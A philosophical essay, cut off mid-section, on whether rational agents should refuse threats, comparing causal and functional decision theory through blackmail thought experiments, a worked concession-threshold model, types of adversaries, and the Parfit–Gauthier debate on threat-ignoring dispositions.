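# Refusing threats from adversaries that do not model your decision procedure

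## Threats, commitments and the case for refusing

A policy of refusing threats is a rule, adopted before any threat arrives, of never giving in to one. Some governments profess such a rule toward kidnappers. Kidnappers want the ransom and gain nothing from harming the hostage in itself, so a kidnapper who is certain that nobody will pay has no reason to take one. The policy therefore deters kidnappers through what they expect before they act. Economists have studied this kind of commitment since the 1950s as part of bargaining theory. Decision theorists later took it up as a test case for rival accounts of rational choice, because an agent benefits from being known to refuse threats, yet once a threat has arrived, the agent does better on that occasion to give in.

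### What counts as a threat

A threat here is a conditional announcement of harm, made to extract a concession, where the threatener would rather not carry out the harm for its own sake. The conditional form alone does little to distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer, since in both cases one party undertakes to bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber in an alley or from a pharmaceutical company selling a cure.

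Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by a baseline, which is how the recipient would have fared without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if the outcome she likes less would leave her worse off than that baseline. A robber who tells a passer-by to hand over her valuables or be hurt is threatening her, because she would normally keep them and come to no harm. A travel agent who withholds a holiday from a customer who doesn't pay is only making an offer, because people who pay nothing normally receive no holiday.

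This fails when people disagree about what is normal. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay opened the modern discussion, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, since it improves on that, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient preferred. Harry Frankfurt thought the appeal to a normal course of events was unstable in any case. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his counterexample of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before but is only a poorer offer, not a threat.

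An agent that wants to refuse threats and still trade has to tell the two apart. Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a post on LessWrong, defined blackmail as a situation in which another agent's decision leaves you with two options, both worse for you than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer. In trade, the default is worse for you than the options on offer. But in both cases the default is no longer available by the time you choose, and the payoffs of the remaining options don't determine which counterfactual to compare them with. Without some way to fix the default, you can't distinguish a stranger who refrains from blowing up your car from one who gives you a gift. Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is not a simple property of the decision problem but a verdict, the way the mind's advice against cooperating feels from the inside. If so, the rule "don't give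 in to blackmail" leaves the hardest part, deciding what counts as blackmail, mostly unexplained. An agent that classifies badly will either pay extortionists or turn away honest sellers.

Commenters under the post tried to repair the definition of the default. One proposed defining it as what the other party would do if they did not think you responded to incentives. On this definition, a bystander who asks for $1,000 before pulling a drowning child out of a pond is an extortionist if he would otherwise have rescued the child anyway, and is selling a service if he would otherwise have walked on. Another commenter objected that "an agent who does not respond to incentives" could describe many different agents, including one who hands over $1,000 as a matter of course. A third suggestion, that you want a threatener to pick someone else and a trader to pick you, seems more useful here. It does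 not settle every borderline case, but it raises the right questions, which are whether being ready to accept proposals of this kind brings more of them and whether you would welcome more.

Threats also differ from warnings, though people confuse the two in everyday speech. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that someone who promises to fight if attacked, or to cut his price if a competitor does, is only communicating his own incentives, since he would do it anyway. Someone else might announce an act that he would have no incentive to perform, such as ramming a car that will not yield. He gains if the other driver believes him and loses if they crash. From here on, "threat" means only this second kind of statement and "warning" means the first, because a reputation for ignoring warnings does not remove the incentive behind them. A warning can also concern harm from another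 source. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that there is a moral difference too, and that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and wrongful in a different way.

Natural hazards are the least like threats. A flood makes no demand, and resolving never to evacuate does not prevent it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a test that shows the difference by asking whether an agent would want to bind itself beforehand. The paper applies this test to two classic puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave a visible $1,000 behind. An agent would want to bind itself, before the prediction, to leaving the $1,000, because that makes the million more likely. In the smoking lesion problem,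 a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent would not want to bind itself against smoking, because the lesion does not model the agent as the predictor does, and is there or not regardless. By the same test, binding oneself to refuse ransom may reduce the number of kidnappings, but binding oneself to ignore floods does not prevent them and leaves one exposed when they come.

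### Acts, policies and commitments

An act is something an agent does on one occasion. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face, including those that never arise. Someone who compares acts after receiving a demand asks whether paying or refusing leaves her better off from then on. Comparing policies also requires considering how often each one leads to a demand. The two comparisons can rank paying and refusing in opposite orders.

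A commitment is a policy that an agent will follow even when a different act would serve it better at the time. Schelling based his account of bargaining on the observation that losing this freedom can be an advantage. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. If the seller sees the bet and cannot undo it, he must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

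Threateners especially need commitments because they would prefer not to carry out what they have announced. Schelling listed several ways to commit, including staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. Each of these leaves the victim with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid disaster.

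Victims can also bind themselves in advance, and Schelling's examples use mundane methods. A police officer writes the car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, so that no threat from the driver can make the ticket disappear. Banks put time locks on their vaults. Yale denied its instructors the power to change a grade once they had recorded it. In each case, nobody gains by threatening a person who cannot comply. But Schelling insisted that victims must show their obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, because obstinacy discovered afterwards only guarantees the damage. If the victim's resolve fails to convince the threatener and he commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

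An outside device is only one way to become a reliable refuser. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz points out that an agent's preferences can have the same effect. A man so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay her will refuse for ordinary reasons, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. A third way depends on how the agent reasons. Elsewhere, Schwarz traces how the advice to bind oneself before a problem arises leads to theories on which an agent deliberately chooses whatever act the agents who do well are disposed to choose. Such an agent needs neither a contract nor special pride. All three kinds of refuser look the same to someone who predicts only what the agent will do.

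### How the theories judge a demand that has arrived

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. To evaluate an act, a CDT agent imagines performing it, lets everything causally downstream change, and holds the rest of the world fixed. A demand that has already arrived is held fixed, so the agent complies if the threatened harm is worse than giving up what is demanded and the threatener is bound to inflict that harm on refusal.

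If a CDT agent is offered a binding commitment to refuse before the threatener decides whether to threaten, it will accept and even pay for it, because committing at that point reduces threats. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, since it means that, by the theory's own standard, CDT agents should stop using it for future problems as soon as they can. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence and regard the inconsistency over time as rational.

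Functional decision theory (FDT) instead treats an agent as controlling the output of its decision procedure, which is the process, such as a program or a way of reasoning, that produces its choices. The same procedure can run in the agent, in a copy of the agent, or in the model that someone else uses to predict the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will display 7336 if they add 6288 and 1048, and no signal needs to pass between them. An FDT agent therefore asks which output of its procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that every accurate prediction of that output would change with it. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, summarizes the rule as picking the output that has the best effects through all instances of the agent's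 algorithm.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is closely related to FDT. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, a map from everything it might observe to what it would then do, and rates each policy as if it had not yet made the observation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes FDT as a generalization of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, although they present the simpler version that selects acts and believe the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Under both theories, an agent deciding whether to refuse a threat does not treat the demand as settled, because the demand might never have come if the agent's policy were to refuse.

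FDT is incomplete because it requires an agent to consider what would happen if its procedure had returned something else. A function's output on a given input is a matter of logic, so a different output is impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason about such impossibilities. FDT's verdict on threats is also disputed, and Schwarz thinks it insane to refuse a small payment that would avert ruin. The case for refusing is clearest in a problem designed to favour it.

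### The Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares take the problem from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself after starting it. Starting it also sends the agent a letter. The blackmailer predicts the agent perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the letter. In Schelling's terms, the program is her commitment because it leaves the victim with the last clear chance to prevent the harm.

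Suppose the agent's policy is to refuse. Before starting the program, the blackmailer predicts what the agent would do on receiving the letter. Her model applies the agent's own decision procedure to that input, so it predicts a refusal. Starting the program would therefore cost her $1,000,000 and gain her nothing, so she neither starts it nor sends the letter, and the agent loses nothing. Suppose instead that the agent's policy is to pay. The model then predicts payment, so the blackmailer starts the program without risk to herself and sends the letter, and the agent loses $1,000.

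A policy of refusing costs nothing, because a perfect predictor never sends the letter to an agent who would refuse, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. But if the acts are compared after the letter has arrived, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. A CDT agent compares the acts and pays, which is why it receives the letter. The same is true of an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which says to choose the act that would be the best news.

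Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an FDT agent, Fiona, would do if the letter did arrive. She considers two hypotheticals. In one, her procedure pays when it receives the letter, so the blackmailer almost certainly sends it and she loses $1,000. In the other, her procedure refuses, so a letter would almost certainly ruin her, but the probability of a letter drops to about zero. She therefore refuses. She still uses the letter as evidence of which of her possible outputs is at stake (her answer to a letter, as opposed to her conduct on a day without one), but she does not let it rule out the hypothetical in which it was never sent.

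Perfect prediction is a convenience, and the argument survives small errors. Let the blackmailer wrongly expect payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average, against a certain $1,000 for a payer, and Fiona still refuses, even on the occasion when the mistake has happened and the letter is real. The break-even error rate is the demand divided by the harm, here 0.1%. Above it Fiona pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, which looks like a slip for 0.11%. At 0.011% a refuser loses only $110 on average.)

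In XOR Blackmail, which both FDT papers discuss, the agent receives a letter that resembles a threat, but the harm does not depend on her policy. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But her choice does not affect whether the house has termites. If the probability of termites is p, she loses $1,000,000 with probability p whether she is someone who pays or someone who refuses, and if she is someone who pays, she also loses $1,000 with probability 1 − p. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

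### When a threat pays

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example with smaller numbers. An adversary demands 10 from a victim and threatens her with a harm of 100 if she refuses. The adversary loses 2 by making the threat and another 3 by carrying it out. It has bound itself to carry out the threat if she refuses.

| What happens | Adversary | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
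| Threat, victim concedes | 10 − 2 = +8 | −10 |
| Threat, victim refuses | −2 − 3 = −5 | −100 |

Let q be the victim's concession rate, the probability with which her policy gives in to a threat. An adversary that knows q expects to gain 10q − 2 − 3(1 − q) from threatening, which simplifies to 13q − 5. The threat pays only if this exceeds zero. The threshold is therefore

q* = (2 + 3)/(10 + 3) = 5/13, or about 0.385.

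For a demand D, a cost c of making the threat and a cost k of carrying it out, the adversary profits on average only if the victim's concession rate exceeds q* = (c + k)/(D + k). The harm to the victim affects how much she wants to avoid the bottom row of the table, but it is not in the formula because the adversary's decision depends on its own costs and the chance of being paid. Threats are easier to deter when they cost the adversary more to carry out. In the Mechanical Blackmail, where c is zero and k is $1,000,000 against a demand of $1,000, the blackmailer needs a concession rate above 99.9% to profit. If making the threat in the earlier example cost only 0.1 and carrying it out cost nothing, a rate just over 1% would be enough. Bluffing also lowers the threshold. An adversary that never carried out its threats would avoid the cost of 3 for doing so and need only q above 0.2, though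 a victim who knew of the bluff would have no reason to concede.

Against an adversary that knows q, a victim who refuses only some of the time can do worse than one who always concedes. A victim who concedes one time in three receives no threats, because the adversary would lose about 0.67 on each. A victim who concedes two times in five is worth threatening, because the adversary makes an average profit of 0.2 on each threat, and she loses 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64 on average. A victim who always concedes loses 10. Conceding less often therefore increases her average loss until q falls below the threshold, when the threats stop and her loss drops to zero.

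The q in the adversary's calculation is the adversary's estimate of q, and refusal benefits the victim only through that estimate following her actual policy. If the adversary never forms an estimate, or bases it on something other than her policy, she can have a true concession rate of zero and still be threatened, then lose 100. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* made a similar distinction, arguing that you should refuse if the blackmail depends on your refusing, and that if it reaches a committed refuser anyway, it never depended on that. This is too strict for a fallible predictor, which will sometimes threaten a refuser by mistake, but it identifies the assumption that the case for refusing requires, which is that the adversary would threaten the victim if she would pay and would not threaten her otherwise.

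## What an adversary's threat can depend on

An adversary that wants to threaten only people who will pay needs a way to identify them. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail modelled the victim's reasoning, which few real adversaries can do. Many look at what the victim did last time or what people like her usually do, and some threaten everyone they can reach. Whether a policy of refusal deters an adversary depends on what information the adversary uses and whether the victim's policy helped produce it.

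### Four kinds of adversary

| Adversary | Its threat depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Nothing about how the victim, or anyone like her, responds to threats | A program that sends the same extortion email to every address on a list |
| Record-based | What this victim did before | A gang that returns to a firm because the firm paid last year |
| Group-based | What members of the victim's class did before | Kidnappers who look for citizens of a country that usually pays |
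| Procedure-reading | The process that produces the victim's choices | A blackmailer who simulates the victim, or who has read the program that will answer the demand |

A scripted adversary can still select its victims. One that threatens only rich people counts as scripted as long as it would treat those who would refuse and those who would pay the same way. An adversary that pretends to be scripted in order to get paid is responding to incentives, so it belongs with one of the other kinds. Real adversaries also mix methods. For example, a gang may consult a victim's record if she has one and her nationality if she doesn't.

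Macé treats a perfect predictor as a second player who observes the decision-maker's action and makes the best reply to it. Game theorists call such a player a Stackelberg follower. A procedure-reading adversary can be described the same way. The victim moves first, by having a policy, and the adversary threatens only if that is its best reply to the policy. A record-based adversary also moves second, but it has observed only the victim's moves in earlier encounters.

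An adversary that reads an agent's decision procedure must also read how the agent would respond to the correct situation. The Bomb thought experiment, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), shows why this matters. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking Left, because an agent whose procedure takes Left almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill considers this recommendation absurd.

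But the case does not specify what the simulated agent saw, as a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out. If it saw no bomb in Left, it took Left, which was free, so the real bomb must be an error. The real agent can then take Right without changing anything the predictor consulted. The agent's reaction to a visible bomb affects whether there is one only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. Likewise, an extortionist who simulates a firm's ordinary working day learns nothing about how the firm would answer a ransom note, so the firm's policy on them cannot deter him.

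### Would the threat have come anyway?

The same test applies to all four kinds. It compares the victim with a hypothetical second victim who differs only in having the other policy, and who has had it for as long as the adversary has been collecting information. If the second victim would also have received the threat, the threat did not depend on the policy.

Threats can depend on the victim's policy to different degrees, and the dependence can be too weak to make refusing the better policy. The undeterred share is the fraction of encounters in which a threat arrives even though the victim's policy is to refuse. In the invented example above, where the demand is 10 and the harm is 100, a refuser loses ten times as much per threat as a payer. Refusing is therefore better only if refusers receive less than a tenth as many threats as payers do.

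A scripted adversary fails the test by definition, but an adversary that reads the victim's procedure passes, because a different policy would change what it inspects or computes. If the adversary runs its own copy of the procedure, the victim and the copy agree for the same reason the two calculators do. Soares and Levinstein call this relation subjunctive dependence.

Record-based adversaries pass the test indirectly. They model only a target's behaviour, but that behaviour depends on the target's policy, so their threats can depend on it too. Suppose a firm whose policy is to pay received a demand from a gang last year and paid. The gang noted the payment and came back this year. If the firm's policy had been to refuse, the gang would have noted a refusal and might well have gone elsewhere. The policy affected the gang's prediction through the record of the payment, even though the gang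 never simulated or inspected anything and may not know that the firm has a policy.

This route requires that the victim had an earlier occasion to act, that its policy was already in force then, and that the adversary learned what it did. If the firm resolved only yesterday never to pay again, the gang's notes still show last year's payment, and the next threat will come either way. The new policy can only affect threats that arrive after the firm has refused one and adversaries have learned of the refusal.

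A CDT agent facing a demand considers how refusing would affect later threats, as it would any other causal consequence, and it may refuse for that reason alone. But it ignores the fact that its earlier choices came from the same procedure as its current one. An FDT agent takes this into account if the earlier demands were similar enough. When it imagines its procedure refusing now, it imagines that the procedure also refused last year, so the gang had no reason to return.

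One member's policy has only a small effect on the information a group-based adversary uses. If a class has 1,000 members with one recorded encounter each, a member who switches from paying to refusing lowers the class's concession rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The effect is larger if other members decide for the same reasons and would have switched too.

### Many policies fit the same record

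An agent's record lists only what it did in the situations that arose, while its policy also covers all the others. Suppose there are ten kinds of demand, which differ in size, secrecy and the harm threatened. If a policy specifies whether to give in to or refuse each kind, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible policies. After a victim has refused three kinds, 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 policies are consistent with her record. For any kind she has not yet met, 64 of those policies involve giving in and 64 involve refusing.

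Adversaries can infer more than this by assuming that people respond alike to similar demands. The assumption is often reasonable, but the record does not determine which demands count as similar. Three refusals fit a rule of never paying, but they also fit rules of refusing anything below 50, refusing while the press is watching, or refusing three times and then giving in. Policies that randomize are even harder to rule out. A victim who concedes with probability 5/13, the rate at which threatening her breaks even, would refuse three demands in a row about 23% of the time.

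This ambiguity can help the victim as well as harm her. A policy of always refusing and a policy of refusing in public but paying in secret leave the same record as long as the secret holds, so a record-based adversary sends the same threats to both. The victim then loses less under the policy with the secret exception, because she loses 10 instead of 100 when a threat arrives in private. An adversary that could read her decision procedure would find the exception and make all its demands in private.

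An agent whom nobody has ever threatened has no record of how she responds to threats. An adversary that can simulate her can test her response in the simulation, but one that relies on records has to wait until someone threatens her. A committed refuser may have no record because adversaries that can read her decision procedure have always left her alone. To an adversary that relies on records, she looks the same as someone who would give in but whom nobody has noticed yet. That adversary will probably go by how other people behaved, which makes it group-based toward newcomers.

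### MacAskill's discontinuity objection

In his critique of FDT, MacAskill discusses what a prediction depends on, though his example is Newcomb's problem and not threats. One of FDT's main attractions is that it advises one-boxing (leaving the visible $1,000 behind) over two-boxing (taking both boxes). MacAskill argues that FDT gives this advice only when the predictor runs something like the agent's algorithm, which most predictors would not do. One predictor might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Another might know how the agent has acted in the past, and a third might have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour to make it hard to resist. On the most natural reading, he says, FDT treats all of these as mere statistical correlations and tells the agent to two-box.

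The dependence test gives different results for two of these examples. An agent's policy on boxes produces its history of choosing boxes but doesn't affect whether it is Scottish. A commenter who works at MIRI drew a similar distinction between features that you control by deciding whether to one-box and features that you don't. A predictor who consults past choices has results from the agent's procedure without running it, because the agent ran it to make each of those choices.

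Abram Demski, who defends FDT, thought that even nationality might not be fully independent of the choice. In comments on a draft of MacAskill's post, he supposed that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that the tale explains why they two-box. A Scot in that group who imagines one-boxing should perhaps imagine the other readers one-boxing too. That would shift the statistics by up to ten percentage points, which might be enough to change the prediction. In the invented example, threats are not worth making if the group concedes less than about 38.5% of the time, so a ten-point drop would protect a group that concedes 45% of the time but not one that concedes 60%.

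MacAskill also objects that FDT has to draw a sharp line between correlations and predictions, and that any such line is arbitrary. Suppose a physical process, such as a lesion, makes people inclined to one-box and also mechanically causes money to be put in the box. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that another agent examines the lesion, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts the money in. This agent is making a prediction, so a follower of FDT will presumably want to one-box. MacAskill asks why it should matter so much that the influence now passes through an agent, which might be very unsophisticated and understand little or nothing of what it is doing. FDT's advice switches at some level of sophistication, and he finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor's physical make-up could alter what it is rational to do.

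Several people replied that all theories of choice have jumps of this kind. If you are choosing between two hotels and the price of the cheaper one gradually rises, at some point you will switch. Demski made the same point about CDT, whose advice also changes abruptly when the agent's uncertainty about the causal structure shifts a little. This is correct but doesn't fully answer MacAskill. When you switch hotels, the two are equally good, so it hardly matters which you pick. In his sequence of predictors, the stakes seem to jump. Just before FDT's advice changes, two-boxing is better by $1,000 according to FDT, and just after, one-boxing is better by nearly $1,000,000. To answer the objection, a defender of FDT needs a version of the theory in which dependence comes in degrees.

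### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, a variant that appeared in July 2026, attempts this. It needs only a mapping, called an isomorphism, that translates the inputs and outputs of one process into those of the other. The mapping may cover only the part of the behaviour that matters for the decision. This avoids the question of whether two processes run the same algorithm, which MacAskill thinks has no objective answer. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. He says that whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to its users. Pragmatic FDT can map one calculator to the other whatever the sign means.

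The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it. This is the baseline.
2. It searches for isomorphisms that probably hold between its own decision process and some part of the world.
3. For each one, it finds the best way to decide on the assumption that the matching part of the world will follow suit. It weights the result by the probability p that the isomorphism holds, and assumes that with probability 1 − p the world behaves as CDT says.
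4. If the best result beats the baseline, the isomorphism is "exploitable" and the agent acts on it. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends.

MacAskill also worries that some aspect of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, so that an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with every choice it makes. Under pragmatic FDT's exploitability requirement, the agent ignores such a match unless it has reason to believe the match exists and can profit from it.

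The procedure's advice depends on how the predictor works and whether the agent can tell it is being simulated. If the predictor looks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, the agent could exploit the correlation only with evidence that the gene varies with its decision. No one has observed such a gene, so the agent two-boxes and hopes it has the right gene. It also two-boxes when the predictor knows only its nationality. A Scot who understands the situation takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. When the predictor is a faithful simulator, the link to the agent's decision is obvious, and the agent one-boxes. But if the agent becomes clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation, its best policy is to one-box there and two-box in reality.

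A shrewd human predictor falls between the nationality-based predictor and the simulator, with a real but limited ability to predict what others will do. Pragmatic FDT is supposed to two-box in most such cases, but this is hard to derive from the four steps. If the link holds with probability p, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 × p and gives up $1,000, so it is better whenever p is above 0.1%. For a perceptive person, p would surely be higher than that, unless their judgement responds only to an honest manner that the agent can fake while planning to take both boxes.

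The same arithmetic lets the variant answer part of MacAskill's objection. As the evidence for a link grows, the expected gain from one-boxing rises smoothly, and the two options are worth the same at the point where the advice flips, just as the hotels are. But the change is smooth because p measures the agent's confidence. An agent that knew every physical detail of the predictor would still have to decide whether it was a match, and the answer would depend on the agent's standards of proof and skill at finding matches. Pragmatic FDT accepts that agents with different skills will reasonably decide differently. MacAskill separates what makes an act right from the procedure a person should use to choose acts, and he could fairly say that the variant's answer is about procedures.

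A hunch that an adversary can predict people's choices is a good reason to one-box in Newcomb's problem, but refusing a ransom requires much stronger evidence. Suppose that, with probability p, the adversary threatens only those who would pay, and that otherwise it threatens everyone. Refusing is then better than paying only if 1 − p is below the demand divided by the harm, which is the same break-even rate as in the Mechanical Blackmail. In the invented example, p has to be above 90%.

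Pragmatic FDT is also meant to ignore any link through which another agent tries to extort it, and to fall back on CDT. That would be little protection against an ordinary demand, because a CDT agent gives in once the demand has arrived. A pragmatic FDT agent refuses only if it has found a link worth exploiting between its own refusal and the adversary's expectation that it will refuse.

### Are past acts an exploitable link?

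Pragmatic FDT's methods for finding links range from exact copies and faithful simulations to partial matches in behaviour, such as two negotiators from the same culture who respond alike to a low offer but differ in everything else. By this standard, the agent's past self is a strong candidate for a link, because it probably ran nearly the same decision process on nearly the same kind of demand. The adversary need not resemble the agent, since it only looks up what the past self did. The record of what the past self did also passes the check that the gene fails, because anyone can watch the record change with the agent's decisions. The agent can test whether the adversary uses the record by varying its own responses at random and seeing whether the threats vary with them, though each refusal in the test puts 100 at risk.

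The value of the link depends on what the record contains. A victim who has refused every demand so far has probably already been spared some threats, which is the benefit of having had the policy. If a threat arrives anyway and she could pay in secret, the link gives her no reason to refuse, because her earlier refusals were public and do not depend on what she does in private. If the payment would become known, she has an ordinary causal reason to refuse, which CDT already counts in the first step.

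A victim who has always paid is in a worse position. To exploit the link between her present and past choices, she would have to suppose that if she refuses now, her past self refused too, even though she knows it paid. The original form of FDT allows this reasoning because, under it, receiving the demand doesn't rule out the possibility that it never came. Under pragmatic FDT, the reasoning works only if the link probably holds, and her refusal would be good evidence that it doesn't, because it would show that she no longer decides as she used to. She can still gain by refusing, but only through the later threats that her new record prevents.

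## Threats that would come whatever the policy

A committed refuser will sometimes receive a threat anyway, because the adversary made a mistake or never took her policy into account. She must then either refuse and suffer the full threatened harm or abandon the policy. The philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier argued about this situation long before functional decision theory (FDT) existed. They disagreed about whether it is rational to act on a disposition (a settled tendency to behave in a certain way) merely because the disposition was worth having.

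### Parfit's island

Gauthier held that an agent should judge her dispositions, rather than her individual acts, by how well they make her life go. An act is then rational if it comes from a disposition that passes this test. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be advantageous. People can partly detect one another's dispositions and exclude likely cheats from their agreements, so it is in a person's interest to be trustworthy. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit replied that the same argument covers ignoring threats, where its results are much harder to accept.

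In his example, Your Fatal Threat, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One of them always carries out his threats, and he tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. She can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who refuses whatever the consequences, and she manages it. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut, and if she refuses, they will both die.

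Parfit tests three versions of Gauthier's view against this case. Under principle (A), it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed it would make our lives go better. The islander had excellent reasons for becoming a threat-ignorer, so (A) implies that it is rational for her to refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later adopted a weaker principle.

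Principle (B) adds that we must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so the islander may hand over the coconut. Parfit then supposes that she would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying an order that would have proved fatal. In that case acquiring the disposition did make her life go better, so (B) again makes it rational to refuse. Parfit sees no reason why she should act on the disposition and die just because it once saved her life.

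Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, since someone might answer that death is no worse than slavery. If she gives up the coconut, she will soon be free. Gauthier has to agree that she should now try to lose her disposition. Parfit argues that if keeping the disposition would be irrational, Gauthier cannot insist that acting on it is still rational.

Principle (C) requires that the disposition be making our lives go better at the time we act. It allows the islander to give in to the threat in every version of the story, but it doesn't support the conclusion Gauthier wanted. When someone could break a promise secretly and quickly, being trustworthy is not in her interest at that moment, so (C) allows her to break it.

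Parfit also rejects (C), because of an example he calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. But suppose the robber saw him take the drug and is already convinced. Burning the manuscripts then does only harm, yet (C) still implies that burning them is rational, because being mad is in the man's interest at that time.

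Gauthier considered the objection that the islander's disposition was too crude and should have included an exception for threats that would be disastrous to ignore. He replied that any such exception might have made the disposition less valuable in advance. This is plausible on the island, where a man who could detect the exception would make only threats that fell under it.

Parfit agrees that the islander was right to become a threat-ignorer. He thinks her disposition protects her, but the refusal it leads to is an unwelcome side effect that we need not call rational. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, made the same argument to readers of LessWrong, many of whom thought it rational to act on whatever dispositions one would wish to have. In Chappell's version, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and his neighbour Tom, who wears a bomb, leaves him alone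 until a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Chappell concludes that Joe was sensible to take the pill, but that refusing Tom now is as foolish as Tom's making the threat.

### Gauthier's revised test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives up part of his earlier view. He still judges ways of deliberating by their effects on the agent's life, including the agreements they make possible. But he now holds that an agent should act on a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it.

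A farmer who promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own can pass this test. Keeping the promise takes time and effort, but the neighbour would not have helped him without it. Someone whose threat has failed cannot pass the test in the same way, because the threat gained him nothing and carrying it out would only leave him worse off. For this reason, Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

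On Gauthier's account, a general policy of making threats can still be rational, because the gains from threats that worked may outweigh the losses from carrying out those that failed. He excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. Gains from the rest of the policy could never make up for that disaster, so a rational agent would not carry out such a threat. Since she knows this about herself, she cannot sincerely make one.

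Gauthier mentions only in passing that a policy of resisting threats may be rational, but his test is easy to apply to a victim. In the invented example, suppose that a payer would receive a demand in every encounter with an adversary, and that a refuser receives only one in her life. Her refusal costs 100, as much as ten payments of 10. If she expects more than ten encounters in total, including past ones, she is better off with the policy than without one and should refuse. If she expects fewer than ten, she should pay. Parfit's objection about past benefits applies to this version of the test. An islander whose disposition once saved her life is still better off for having had it, even if it kills her now, so under this test she would have to refuse.

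MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that under Gauthier's limit, people who want above all to reduce the chance of a massive harm cannot deter it, because their aversion to that harm prevents them from sincerely intending to retaliate. Victims have the same problem. The worse the harm, the harder it is for a victim to sincerely resolve to refuse, and an adversary that can read her reasoning will notice. MacIntosh proposes changing one's aims first, so that carrying out the commitment serves the new ones. A victim who did this would resemble Schwarz's proud man, who prefers ruin to paying his blackmailer.

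### Schwarz's objection and the two standards

Schwarz raises a similar case against FDT. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret if you pay him $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely reliably but not infallibly, so even someone who follows FDT could end up in this position. You are certain that nothing like it will happen to you again, so refusing would send no useful signal. FDT's reason for refusing is that blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since the blackmailer has already approached you and you cannot change that.

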